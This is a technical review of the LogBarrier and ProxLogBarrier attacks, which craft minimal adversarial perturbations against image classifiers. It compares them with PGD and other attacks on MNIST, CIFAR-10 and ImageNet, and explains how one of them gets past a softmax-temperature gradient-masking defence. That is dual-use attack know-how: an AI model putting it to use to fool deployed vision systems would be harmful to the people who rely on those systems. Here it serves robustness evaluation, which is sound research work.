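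This argument applies when the attacker computes the margin from the logits. If the attacker uses probabilities instead and the model is very confident, the margin is close to 1 at almost every misclassified image, and the barrier has almost no gradient there. The distance term then moves the image straight towards the clean one until it nears the boundary, where the barrier takes effect. Finlay and colleagues say this is why LogBarrier can succeed where PGD has no gradient to follow. Pooladian and colleagues defined ProxLogBarrier with logits but found that probabilities worked better on ImageNet.

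### The ℓ∞ norm and the top five classes

The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient is zero for every other pixel. LogBarrier replaces it with a smooth approximation,

Σᵢ |δᵢ| exp(α|δᵢ|) / Σᵢ exp(α|δᵢ|).

This is a weighted average of the absolute changes in which larger changes get more weight. As α grows, it approaches the largest change. For δ = (0.12, 0, −0.05), the average is 0.081 with α = 10 and 0.1199 with α = 100.

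Larger images need a larger α. If one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 0.12 and the others stay the same, the formula gives only 0.014 with α = 50, because the many unchanged values pull the average down. With α = 100, it gives 0.118.

But a large α brings back the original problem. In the three-pixel example, the slopes for the two changed pixels are 0.78 and 0.19 with α = 10. With α = 100, they are 1.01 and −0.005, so a gradient step again reduces only the largest change and slightly increases the smaller one.

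On ImageNet, researchers often count an attack as successful only if the right class is no longer among the model's five highest scores. LogBarrier then needs a starting image that meets this condition, and it uses five barrier terms:

−μ Σₖ log(f₍ₖ₎(x′) − f_y(x′)), for k from 1 to 5,

where f₍ₖ₎ is the k-th highest score. The fifth term usually dominates, because it has the least slack. If the five gaps are 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the smallest accounts for 72 per cent of the sum of μ divided by the gap. ProxLogBarrier uses only the fifth constraint, which implies the other four.

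### Why some distances need a proximal step

A smooth approximation can make the ℓ∞ norm usable, but the ℓ1 and ℓ0 norms cause different problems for gradient steps. The slope of the ℓ1 norm with respect to each pixel's change is 1 or −1, however small the change is. If a pixel has changed by 0.004 and the step size is 0.01, the change then alternates between −0.006 and 0.004. It never reaches zero, so the perturbation does not become sparse. The gradient of the ℓ0 norm is zero wherever it exists, so it gives no direction.

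ProxLogBarrier takes a gradient step on the barrier alone and then handles the distance with its proximal operator. From the current image x′, it computes

z = x′ + hμ ∇m(x′) / m(x′),

where h is the step size. It then finds the image u that minimises

D(u − x) + ‖u − z‖² / (2τ).

This second step moves z towards the clean image, and τ controls how far. The attack then clips the pixels and backtracks as LogBarrier does. Both papers write λ for the barrier weight, which this report calls μ. The second paper uses μ for the proximal parameter, which this report calls τ.

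Like ProxLogBarrier, PGD alternates a gradient step with a proximal step, since its projection is the proximal operator of the indicator function. PGD uses the gradient step for the loss and the proximal step for the budget, whereas ProxLogBarrier uses them for the barrier and the distance, respectively.

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) had already used a proximal step for an ℓ∞ penalty, because a gradient step accounts for the penalty in only a few coordinates. *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) compares how fast the two kinds of step converge. After T steps, the error falls in proportion to 1/√T for gradient steps on a non-smooth function and to 1/T for proximal steps. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 would take 10,000 gradient steps or 100 proximal steps. These rates are for convex problems, so they only suggest what might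 happen in an attack on a network.

The standard proximal gradient method uses the same step size for both parts, but ProxLogBarrier uses separate step sizes, h and τ. This is equivalent to the standard method with step size τ and a barrier weight of hμ/τ. With h = 0.1 and τ = 1, the effective barrier weight is a tenth of μ.

Pooladian and colleagues motivate the attack with a convergence theorem that assumes a limit on how fast the gradient changes. A log barrier's gradient changes arbitrarily fast near the decision boundary, so the theorem does not strictly apply where the attack ends. Perhaps partly for this reason, ProxLogBarrier stores the closest misclassified image it has found. In the two-pixel example, this would have kept the image at distance 0.25 when the second step moved away from it.

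### The proximal step for different distances

For the usual norms, the proximal step is easy to compute. Here it is applied to the perturbation δ = (0.12, 0, −0.05):

| Distance | What the step does | τ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Moves every change towards zero by τ and stops at zero (soft thresholding) | 0.06 | (0.06, 0, 0) |
| ℓ2 | Shortens the perturbation by τ and keeps its direction | 0.065 | (0.06, 0, −0.025) |
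| ℓ∞ | Lowers the largest changes to a common level, by τ in total | 0.09 | (0.04, 0, −0.04) |
| ℓ0 | Resets every change of at most √(2τ) and keeps the rest (hard thresholding) | 0.005 | (0.12, 0, 0) |

The threshold for ℓ0 follows from comparing how much keeping or resetting a changed pixel adds to the objective of the proximal problem. Keeping it adds 1 through the ℓ0 norm, while resetting it adds δᵢ²/(2τ) through the second term. Resetting adds less if |δᵢ| is below √(2τ).

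With the published setting of τ = 1, the threshold is 1.41, which is more than any valid pixel can change. Thresholding therefore keeps a change only if the gradient step has just pushed the pixel far outside the box. This may be why Pooladian and colleagues found the ℓ0 step "far too strict" on ImageNet, where they used the ℓ1 step instead.

Backtracking can also undo the sparsity. Suppose the previous perturbation is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the proximal step reduces it to (0.5, 0, 0), which no longer fools the model. Backtracking halfway gives (0.5, 0.15, 0.1), which changes all three pixels again.

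The ℓ0 step in ProxLogBarrier treats each colour value separately. Matyasko and Chau use a version that keeps or resets all three colour values of a pixel together, to minimise the number of changed pixels.

The ℓ∞ step can reduce many pixels at once, but the reductions sum to at most τ. On ImageNet, Pooladian and colleagues used τ = 3 and 2,500 iterations, so the proximal steps could remove at most 7,500 in total. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so this averages about 0.05 per value. An attack that starts from strong noise may therefore run out of iterations before it gets close to the clean image, which could help explain its weak ℓ∞ results on ImageNet.

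Pooladian and colleagues also apply the method to total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels of the perturbation. A uniform tint changes every pixel by the same amount, so its total variation is zero and only the allowed range of pixel values limits it.

The proximal step for total variation moves the changes to neighbouring pixels towards each other. For two pixels with changes of 0.12 and 0.04, a step with τ = 0.01 gives 0.11 and 0.05. With τ = 0.04 or more, both become 0.08. The average stays the same, so the step smooths the perturbation without removing a tint. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the attack often produced images with a slight colour shift. For whole images, this step has no simple formula, and Pooladian and colleagues used an existing numerical solver.

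### The projections that remain

Both attacks still project onto the pixel box after every step. In ProxLogBarrier, this can make the proximal step less effective, because the proximal operator of a sum of functions is generally not the composition of their separate operators (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022, *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*).

Suppose a gradient step gives δ = (0.12, 0.10), but the first pixel can increase by only 0.02 before it reaches 1. With τ = 0.04, the ℓ∞ step lowers both changes to 0.09, and clipping then gives (0.02, 0.09). Three quarters of the ℓ∞ step's reduction went to the first pixel, which clipping would have cut back anyway. Handling the distance and the box constraint in a single step gives (0.02, 0.06), whose largest change is a third smaller.

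Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed compute this joint step in an attack on models that assign a class to every pixel. For any limit on the largest change, clipping gives the best image, so they only need to search for the limit. The search takes at most 29 rounds and no passes through the network. For ℓ1, clipping after the proximal step gives the exact answer, because the problem separates into one convex problem per pixel.

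Most of the proximal steps are closely related to projections. For any norm, the proximal step equals z − x minus the projection of z − x onto a ball of radius τ in the dual norm. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's duals. For ℓ∞ attacks, ProxLogBarrier therefore has to project onto an ℓ1 ball, which requires sorting, while PGD only has to clip.

ProxLogBarrier is impractical for a perceptual distance because its proximal step would be a separate optimisation problem with many network passes, much like the projection in PGD. LogBarrier needs only the gradient of the distance, so it can handle a perceptual distance that is smooth.

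## How did these attacks compare with PGD in tests?

Most of the evidence on LogBarrier and ProxLogBarrier comes from the two 2019 papers that introduced them. Each tested its attack on 1,000 random images from MNIST, 1,000 from CIFAR-10 and 500 from ImageNet. On ImageNet, an attack succeeded only if it pushed the correct class out of the model's top five predictions. The rival attacks came from Foolbox, a library of attack implementations, and ran mostly at its default settings.

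Both papers predate AutoAttack, so they compare barrier attacks with PGD as people ran it in 2019, not with the best current version. The success rate at a distance budget is the share of images that the attack got the model to misclassify within that distance.

### LogBarrier's first results

*The LogBarrier adversarial attack* reports that LogBarrier beat PGD on every dataset in ℓ2. On MNIST, with a budget of 2.3, LogBarrier succeeded on 99.1 per cent of images and PGD on 52.6 per cent. On ImageNet, with a budget of 1, the rates were 98.4 per cent for LogBarrier and 90.0 per cent for PGD.

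LogBarrier's lead over other attacks that minimise distance was often smaller. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which adds a penalty for failing to fool the model, reached 98.5 per cent on MNIST. The Boundary attack, which moves a misclassified image towards the clean one without using gradients, equalled LogBarrier on one CIFAR-10 network and came within 0.3 points on another. On ImageNet, however, Carlini–Wagner reached only 74.9 per cent and Boundary only 48.8 per cent.

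LogBarrier's advantage over PGD on ImageNet came mainly from the images that were hardest to attack. Its average ℓ2 distance was only slightly lower, at 0.38 compared with 0.42 for PGD. But PGD's distances had a standard deviation of 0.56, about twice LogBarrier's 0.26, so PGD needed a much larger perturbation for some images.

For the ℓ∞ norm, Finlay and colleagues compared LogBarrier with iterative FGSM, which is PGD without the random start. LogBarrier had the higher success rate on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 (94.8 per cent against 73.4) and on both CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. On ImageNet at 8/255 its success rate was lower, at 95.2 per cent against 99.6. They call that difference slight, but LogBarrier also made much larger changes to the images, with the largest pixel change averaging 3.2/255 against 0.6/255 for iterative FGSM.

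### The softmax-temperature test

Finlay and colleagues also tested a defence that hides the gradient by changing the temperature of the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. In their convention, raising the temperature is equivalent to multiplying all the logits by a constant, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1.

For the picture with scores of 4.1 for cat, 3.2 for dog and −1.0 for fox, the softmax gives cat a probability of 71 per cent. If the defender multiplies the scores by 20, the probability of dog falls to about 15 in a billion. The model still classifies the picture as a cat and the decision boundary does not move, but the gradient of the cross-entropy almost vanishes.

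| Model and ℓ∞ budget | LogBarrier, before | LogBarrier, after | Iterative FGSM, before | Iterative FGSM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.8% | 99.8% | 62.5% | 32.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98.7% | 54.4% | 75.8% | 43.9% |

Finlay and colleagues conclude that LogBarrier easily overcomes the defence because it needs the model's gradient only near the decision boundary, while iterative FGSM needs it from the first step.

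The MNIST result supports this conclusion, but the CIFAR-10 result supports it only partly. On CIFAR-10, LogBarrier still did better than iterative FGSM, which never fooled the model on 90 per cent of the images. But with the defence, the distance LogBarrier needed to reach 90 per cent rose from 2/255 to 39/255. The defence doesn't move the decision boundary, so a perfect attack would have found the same distances as before.

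The drop also suggests that LogBarrier computed the margin from probabilities, because the defence would not have changed the attack's steps if the margin had been computed from logits. When the margin is computed from probabilities, the defence makes the zone in which the barrier acts about 20 times thinner. A step of fixed size can then easily jump over that zone, which is probably why the attack got worse.

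A white-box attacker can undo the scaling or use a loss that it doesn't affect, as Croce and Hein did with PGD. The test therefore shows a weakness of the cross-entropy loss rather than of projection.

### ProxLogBarrier on sparse perturbations

ProxLogBarrier's most distinctive results are for the ℓ0 norm, which LogBarrier could not handle. *A principled approach for generating adversarial images under non-smooth dissimilarity metrics* compares it with three other sparse attacks. SparseFool uses a linear approximation of the decision boundary, JSMA changes the pixels with the most influence on the scores, and Pointwise resets pixels one at a time without using gradients. The median number of changed values was:

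| Dataset | ProxLogBarrier | SparseFool | JSMA | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 | 11 | 25 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 | 3,071 | 84 | 80 |
| ImageNet | 268 | 1,175 | No result | No result |

The SparseFool result on CIFAR-10 is clearly wrong, because it means the attack changed all but one of an image's 3,072 colour values. Pooladian and colleagues blame an error in the library. As a check, they attacked a different network, an 18-layer ResNet, and SparseFool changed a median of 1.4 per cent of the pixels (about 14 pixels, or at most 43 colour values), close to the 1.27 per cent its inventors had reported. ProxLogBarrier's lead on CIFAR-10 may therefore be much smaller than the table shows, or may not exist.

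Adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks gave no protection against ProxLogBarrier's sparse perturbations. On MNIST, the median number of changed values stayed at 6. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 39 to 13, so the defended model was easier to attack. On ImageNet, Pooladian and colleagues instead penalised large input gradients during training, which raised the median from 268 to 691.

The tests did not include a version of PGD for ℓ0, so these results don't show whether the barrier method improves on projection for sparse attacks. For total variation, the researchers found no other attack to compare with. The median total variation of the perturbation was 2.52 on MNIST, 1.36 on CIFAR-10 and 13.4 on ImageNet.

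### ProxLogBarrier against PGD in ℓ2 and ℓ∞

For the other two norms, Pooladian and colleagues did include PGD. "Defended" means adversarially trained for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and gradient-regularised for ImageNet.

| Test and budget | ProxLogBarrier | PGD | ProxLogBarrier, defended | PGD, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, MNIST, 2.3 | 99.4% | 70.0% | 92.9% | 45.7% |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10, 120/255 | 99.8% | 73.3% | 35.4% | 34.7% |
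| ℓ2, ImageNet, 1 | 89.4% | 70.6% | 28.2% | 22.6% |
| ℓ∞, MNIST, 0.3 | 100% | 80.9% | 32.9% | 23.6% |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98.6% | 87.0% | 44.1% | 46.1% |
| ℓ∞, ImageNet, 8/255 | 33.8% | 98.6% | 18.8% | 96.6% |

In ℓ2, ProxLogBarrier beat PGD in every test, though by less than one percentage point on the defended CIFAR-10 model. The Carlini–Wagner attack did best on that model, at 38.7 per cent. In ℓ∞, ProxLogBarrier was clearly ahead of PGD on the undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, about level on the defended CIFAR-10 model, and far behind on ImageNet. Its median distance on the undefended ImageNet model was 17/255, about 27 times PGD's.

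Pooladian and colleagues attribute the ImageNet failure to "very poor decision boundaries" under ℓ∞. A barrier attack moves along the decision boundary, so it works less well if the boundary is irregular. PGD does not follow the boundary, so it is freer to search for a misclassified image and can find one quickly.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with another result in the same test. DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the model as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary, succeeded on 100 per cent of the images at 8/255 and 93.6 per cent at 2/255. If irregular boundaries were the problem, they should have hindered DeepFool too.

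It seems more likely that ProxLogBarrier ran out of iterations on the way from its noisy starting point, since each proximal step can remove only a limited amount of the perturbation. Results for the later PDPGD attack also suggest this. Matyasko and Chau note that PDPGD also uses proximal steps but can start from any image, whereas ProxLogBarrier needs a misclassified one. Cinà and colleagues found that PDPGD was one of the best ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet.

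### Why do the two papers disagree about LogBarrier?

Pooladian and colleagues also reran the original LogBarrier attack, and some of their results differ greatly from the earlier ones. The table shows success rates for LogBarrier and PGD in both papers. For ℓ∞, the PGD figures from the LogBarrier paper are for iterative FGSM.

| Test and budget | LogBarrier, LogBarrier paper | LogBarrier, ProxLogBarrier paper | PGD, LogBarrier paper | PGD, ProxLogBarrier paper |
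|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, MNIST, 2.3 | 99.1% | 98.9% | 52.6% | 70.0% |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 (ResNeXt), 120/255 | 99.9% | 84.0% | 59.8% | 73.3% |
| ℓ2, ImageNet, 1 | 98.4% | 88.3% | 90.0% | 70.6% |
| ℓ∞, MNIST, 0.3 | 94.8% | 73.9% | 73.4% | 80.9% |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 (ResNeXt), 8/255 | 98.7% | 93.1% | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| ℓ∞, ImageNet, 8/255 | 95.2% | 7.7% | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| ℓ∞, adversarially trained MNIST, 0.3 | 95.4% | 11.9% | 53.8% | 23.6% |
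| ℓ∞, adversarially trained CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.1% | 28.3% | 54.9% | 46.1% |

LogBarrier's rate was lower in the ProxLogBarrier paper in all eight tests, while PGD's rose in four and fell in four. If the models or images had been harder to attack the second time, both attacks would probably have done worse. This may partly explain the ImageNet results in ℓ2, where LogBarrier's rate fell by 10 points and PGD's by 19. It can't explain the results in ℓ∞, where LogBarrier's rate fell sharply and PGD's barely changed.

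The two papers' set-ups differed in a few ways. Finlay and colleagues downloaded their ImageNet model from the PyTorch website, while Pooladian and colleagues cite other sources for a network of the same type. Both groups say they chose their images at random, but nothing indicates that they used the same ones. Pooladian and colleagues define the barrier with logits and switch to probabilities only for ImageNet, whereas the temperature test suggests that Finlay and colleagues used probabilities. The starting noise may also have differed. For ℓ∞, Finlay and colleagues changed about 1 per cent of the pixel values in each round, while Pooladian and colleagues used uniform noise, at least for their own attack.

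The most important missing details are the number and size of the steps LogBarrier took when Pooladian and colleagues reran it. Finlay and colleagues list all their LogBarrier settings, but Pooladian and colleagues list the settings for ProxLogBarrier and write that the other attacks ran at their implementation defaults.

The attack seems to have made little progress on ImageNet. Its median ℓ∞ distance was 0.616, more than half of the full pixel range. Quadrupling the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 raised the success rate only from 7.6 to 7.7 per cent. Most of these successes were probably photographs that the model misclassified without any perturbation. On the defended ImageNet model, LogBarrier's median ℓ2 distance was 63, equivalent to changing every colour value by 16 per cent of its range. That distance seems to reflect the starting noise rather than optimisation.

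Neither paper explains the discrepancy, although Finlay, Pooladian and Oberman co-wrote both. The October 2019 conference poster for *The LogBarrier adversarial attack* still gives 95.2 per cent for ImageNet, even though the ProxLogBarrier paper had already appeared.

A high success rate is stronger evidence than a low one, because each misclassified image close to the original proves that such an image exists. Barring measurement error, a high rate means the model is vulnerable, whereas a low rate can mean either that the model is robust or that the attack failed. PGD's 98.6 per cent shows that almost every ImageNet photograph had an adversarial image within 8/255, so LogBarrier's 7.7 per cent reflects a failed run. The 95.2 per cent may well be correct for LogBarrier with good settings, but the attack is evidently easy to get wrong.

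### Did adversarial training barely help?

The disagreement matters most for Finlay and colleagues' claim that adversarial training hardly changes the distance needed to perturb all MNIST images. To fool the model on 90 per cent of them, LogBarrier needed an ℓ∞ distance of 0.23 on the undefended model and 0.29 on the defended one. Iterative FGSM needed 0.46 and 0.65, so it made both models look more robust than they were.

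In the same experiment, the defence did help at smaller distances, cutting LogBarrier's success rate from 15.7 to 2.9 per cent at a budget of 0.1. Finlay and colleagues report the same but less pronounced behaviour on CIFAR-10, though there the distance for 90 per cent of the images rose from 2/255 to 24/255.

The later results also contradict the claim for MNIST. In Pooladian and colleagues' tests, adversarial training roughly doubled the median distance for both ProxLogBarrier (from 0.167 to 0.324) and PGD (from 0.176 to 0.337). At a budget of 0.3, ProxLogBarrier's success rate fell from 100 to 32.9 per cent, and none of the other three attacks exceeded 23.6 per cent on the defended model.

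The two defended MNIST models were probably not equally robust. Iterative FGSM succeeded on 53.8 per cent of images against the first, more than twice PGD's rate against the second. If Finlay and colleagues' measurements are correct, one adversarially trained model was vulnerable at 0.3. That doesn't support a general conclusion about adversarial training, because a similarly trained model resisted four attacks much better.

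Finlay and colleagues also attacked an MNIST model whose error is mathematically guaranteed not to exceed 5.82 per cent under any attack within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1. Neither LogBarrier nor iterative FGSM raised the error above 3 per cent. A bug that counted failed attacks as successes would probably have pushed the measured error above the guaranteed limit, so this result is evidence against a gross measurement error.

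### Were the rivals tuned fairly?

Finlay and colleagues chose separate settings for LogBarrier in ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and describe the tuning as relatively quick. In ℓ∞, the attack could run for up to 25 stages of 1,000 steps each. For ImageNet, Pooladian and colleagues changed the distance, the step sizes and, for ℓ∞, the number of iterations in ProxLogBarrier. Most of the competing attacks were not tuned in this way. The exceptions were the Boundary attack, which had a limit of 5,000 iterations in the LogBarrier paper, and SparseFool, which used its inventors' settings in the ProxLogBarrier paper.

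PGD clearly performed below its potential. On the undefended ResNeXt for CIFAR-10, LogBarrier found adversarial images within 8/255 for 98.7 per cent of test images, so a good attack would have found them too, but iterative FGSM found them for only 75.8 per cent. Neither paper reports PGD's step size or number of iterations, or how the budget varied to produce a distance for each image.

Even nominally identical tests gave different results. Finlay and colleagues report a rate of 73.4 per cent for iterative FGSM on undefended MNIST at 0.3 in one table and 62.5 per cent in another, although they used the same 1,000 images. The rates for the competing attacks also seem to be based on different numbers of images. A rate calculated from 1,000 images must be a multiple of 0.1 per cent, but the exact figure for PGD on MNIST in ℓ2 is 52.58 per cent, so some images evidently dropped out of the count.

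Cinà and colleagues later tested Foolbox's version of iterative FGSM under more careful conditions. They allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the network per image. For attacks that need a fixed budget, they searched for the smallest budget that worked, first by doubling or halving it and then by bisection, with ten runs in total. Iterative FGSM came close to the best ℓ∞ attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so much of the gap in the 2019 papers was probably due to how PGD was run. The ℓ2 results for the barrier attacks are more convincing, because those attacks also compared well with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the distance directly.

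### Where minimum-distance attacks stand now

No later benchmark appears to have run either barrier attack. Cinà and colleagues' comparison of 102 implementations includes neither. Matyasko and Chau mention ProxLogBarrier as similar to their own attack. In their introduction, Rony and colleagues divide most minimum-distance attacks into penalty methods and methods tailored to a particular norm, without mentioning barriers.

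Researchers still want minimum-distance attacks, partly because without them, as *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) points out, they would have to run PGD at many budgets to detect the same small changes in robustness.

To rank attacks, Cinà and colleagues plot a model's accuracy against the perturbation budget and measure the area under the curve. A strong attack lowers accuracy at small budgets, so its area is small. They compare each attack with an ideal one that uses the smallest perturbation any tested attack found for each image. If the model has a clean accuracy of 0.9 and the ideal attack reduces it to zero at a budget of 1, the largest possible area is 0.9. If the ideal attack leaves an area of 0.30 and the tested attack leaves 0.36, the tested attack scores (0.9 − 0.36) / (0.9 − 0.30), or 90 out of 100. Its final score is the average over several models.

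| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | FMN, 85.3 | σ-zero |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | Auto-PGD, 90.9 | Auto-PGD |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9 | Auto-PGD, 92.9 | DDN |
| ℓ∞ | Auto-PGD with target classes, 97.6 | Auto-PGD, 97.5 | Auto-PGD with target classes |

Projection is still common among the leading attacks. DDN projects onto an ℓ2 ball at each step, shrinking the ball when the model misclassifies the example and enlarging it when the model classifies it correctly. FMN extends this idea to other norms. Auto-PGD was designed for a fixed budget, but with a search over budgets it matches or beats most attacks designed to minimise distance. Cinà and colleagues have an interest in the ranking because some of them helped to develop σ-zero, FMN and DDN, but they have published their code.

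Results have changed the most for the ℓ0 norm, where ProxLogBarrier once claimed the best. *σ-zero* (2024) reports that its attack consistently beat all competing ℓ0 attacks in this benchmark. PDPGD, which handles ℓ0 with a proximal step much like ProxLogBarrier's, scored only 39.3 on CIFAR-10 and 53.6 on ImageNet. Those scores don't show how ProxLogBarrier would do, but its thresholding step is no longer an obvious strength.

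Work on sparse defences has also moved to other attacks. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) tests its CIFAR-100 models with sparse versions of PGD, a gradient attack called SAIF, and two attacks that don't use gradients. When attacks could change ten pixels, one model's accuracy was 56.8 and 58.0 per cent against the sparse PGD attacks, but 41.6 per cent against a random search called Sparse-RS. Testing only with gradient attacks of any kind can therefore overstate robustness to sparse changes, at least on small images, where a random search has fewer pixels to try.

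The need for a misclassified starting image has also fallen out of favour. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), which introduced FMN, lists it as a drawback of the Brendel–Bethge attack, which starts from such an image and follows the decision boundary. In Cinà and colleagues' benchmark, Foolbox's version of the Brendel–Bethge attack fooled the CIFAR-10 models on only 38 to 43 per cent of images, even with no limit on the perturbation. They regard such failures as signs of faulty implementation or incorrect use, so the result is little evidence about the underlying idea. It does show that an attack whose starting step is easy to get wrong can do badly when other people run it at default settings.

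In such a benchmark, LogBarrier could also run out of passes before it first lowers the barrier weight. A limit of 2,000 passes allows about 1,000 gradient steps, and with the published ℓ∞ settings, the first of the attack's 25 stages could use them all.

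## What does the barrier cost in iterations, time and tuning?

Each time a barrier attack lowers the barrier weight, the next problem is harder for gradient descent because the objective becomes very steep in some directions while staying fairly flat in others. This is known as ill-conditioning. *Interior Methods for Nonlinear Optimization* (Forsgren, Gill and Wright, 2002) attributes the decline of barrier methods after the 1960s to "vague but continuing anxiety" about them. Ill-conditioning is a more specific reason for concern about attacks that use only gradients.

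### Steep towards the edge, flat along it

In the linear model, differentiating the barrier term −μ log(ε² − ‖δ‖²) twice gives the matrix

(2μ/s) I + (4μ/s²) δδᵀ, with s = ε² − ‖δ‖².

The loss is linear and adds no curvature. For a perturbation of length r, the curvature is 2μ/s in any direction along the edge of the ball and 2μ/s + 4μr²/s² in the direction towards it. The ratio of the two is

1 + 2r² / (ε² − r²).

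With ε = 1, the solution for a given μ satisfies 1 − r² = 2μr. The curvature is 1/r along the edge and 1/r + 1/μ towards it. As μ falls, the curvature along the edge stays close to 1, while the curvature towards the edge grows without limit.

A gradient step of size h multiplies a small error in a direction with curvature c by 1 − hc, so the error grows if h exceeds 2/c. The direction with the highest curvature therefore limits the step size for all directions, and the error shrinks slowly in directions with low curvature.

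| μ | Curvature along the edge | Curvature towards the edge | Ratio | Largest stable step | Steps to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 11.1 | 10 | 0.18 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 101 | 100 | 0.020 | 115 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 1,001 | 1,000 | 0.0020 | 1,150 |

The last column assumes the best fixed step size and an error that has a component along the edge. When an attack on the linear model starts from the clean image, the error has no such component, because the loss gradient always points the same way. On a network, the gradient changes direction as the image changes.

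The pixel box can make the ratio even larger. *Fast Linear Convergence of Randomized BFGS* (2020) shows that, for linear constraints, each constraint adds curvature proportional to one over the square of its slack. Suppose μ = 0.01 and the loss pushes a pixel against its limit with a slope of 1. The pixel settles at a slack of 0.01, where the barrier's curvature is 0.01/0.01² = 100. A mid-grey pixel has a slack of 0.5 on both sides and a curvature of 0.08, so the ratio is 1,250. Clipping the pixels instead removes this source of ill-conditioning.

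The worst-case limit on the number of iterations also rises quickly as μ falls. *An adaptive interior-point method with backtracking line search for convex constrained optimization* (2026) proves an upper limit that grows as μ^(−5/3) for a fixed barrier weight, so a tenfold smaller μ raises the limit about 46 times. Hinder and Ye prove a limit for non-convex constraints that grows as μ^(−7/4), which makes the factor about 56. An ordinary attack may need far fewer iterations than either limit allows.

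### Newton steps

A Newton step in effect divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature in that direction, so steep and flat directions converge at similar rates. This is why Boyd and colleagues describe Newton's method as the usual choice for each stage.

Curvature is hard to compute for an image model. A Hessian-vector product shows how the gradient changes along one direction and takes roughly twice as much work as a gradient. Computing the full matrix of second derivatives takes one product per pixel value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, so one Newton step would take about as much work as 6,000 PGD steps. A 224 × 224 colour image would take 150,528 products. Finlay and colleagues note that variants of Newton's method are usually preferable for small and medium problems, but they chose gradient descent for LogBarrier because of computational constraints.

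*A Log-Barrier Newton-CG Method for Bound Constrained Optimization with Complexity Guarantees* (2019) solves the Newton system approximately with the conjugate gradient method, which uses Hessian-vector products without forming the full Hessian. If 20 products were enough for a useful step, the step would take about as much work as 40 gradients.

For a ReLU network in the min-radius form, the gradient alone may be enough. Between kinks, the margin of such a network is linear in the pixels if the attacker computes it from logits. With the squared ℓ2 distance, the matrix of second derivatives is then 2I + (μ/m²)aaᵀ, where m is the margin and a is its gradient. This matrix has a simple inverse, and the Newton step is

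−½ [ g − μ(a·g) / (2m² + μ‖a‖²) · a ],

where g is the gradient of the whole objective. In the two-pixel example with μ = 0.05, three gradient steps took the image from a distance of 0.5 to 0.29. One Newton step takes it to 0.286, and the solution for this μ is at 0.287. On a real network, a long step crosses many kinks, so the formula would be less accurate. Neither LogBarrier paper tests it.

### How many gradient steps?

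By default, LogBarrier runs at most 25 stages of 1,000 gradient steps each in ℓ∞ and 15 stages of 200 in ℓ2, but a stage ends early if a step moves the image by no more than 10⁻⁶. ProxLogBarrier takes a fixed number of steps, 900 by default and 200 for total variation.

Researchers run PGD for anywhere from 20 steps (Durgule) to a thousand or more. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) runs Auto-PGD for 100 steps with one restart. Doldo and colleagues say strong PGD attacks may need an iteration limit in the thousands.

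| Attack | Maximum gradient steps per run |
|---|---|
| PGD, Durgule | 20 |
| Auto-PGD in ℓ1, *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* | 100 |
| ProxLogBarrier, default | 900 |
| PGD, Doldo and colleagues | 1,000 |
| ProxLogBarrier, ImageNet in ℓ∞ | 2,500 |
| LogBarrier, ℓ2 | 3,000 |
| LogBarrier, ℓ∞ | 25,000 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the barrier attacks, because they return a distance for every image, while one PGD run tests a single perturbation budget. A search over budgets like the one in Cinà and colleagues' benchmark takes 1,000 gradient steps if it uses ten runs of 100 steps. That is about as many as ProxLogBarrier takes, but LogBarrier's step limit in ℓ∞ is still 25 times higher.

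When an attack's barrier is at the decision boundary, backtracking adds forward passes only for rejected images, because the attack can reuse an accepted image's forward pass to compute the next gradient. Finlay and colleagues say they rarely saw a step leave the misclassified region.

The search for a starting image also takes forward passes. LogBarrier adds noise for up to 1,000 rounds, starting at a strength of 0.0005 and increasing it by 1 per cent each round. If the noise is normally distributed and not clipped, the total noise reaches a standard deviation of 0.1 after about 340 rounds. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, these rounds take about as long as 110 gradient steps.

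### Stopping PGD early

PGD often needs far fewer iterations than its limit. Doldo and colleagues attacked 12 robust models and found that, when PGD succeeded, the median number of iterations was two or three. They point out that the PGD implementations in three popular libraries do not check for success during the attack, so they run to the limit even after it has succeeded.

When the model resists the attack, PGD with a fixed step size can enter a cycle, and it can stop as soon as it does. Doldo and colleagues detect cycles by hashing each perturbation and stopping when a hash recurs. They obtain exactly the same robust accuracy as with the full number of iterations.

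On one ImageNet model, this reduced the total from 29.1 million iterations to 2.7 million. Across the 12 models, the average number of iterations per image ranged from 24 to 522, with a limit of 1,000. Two CIFAR-100 models were exceptions, with savings of less than 2 per cent, because PGD rarely entered a cycle within the limit.

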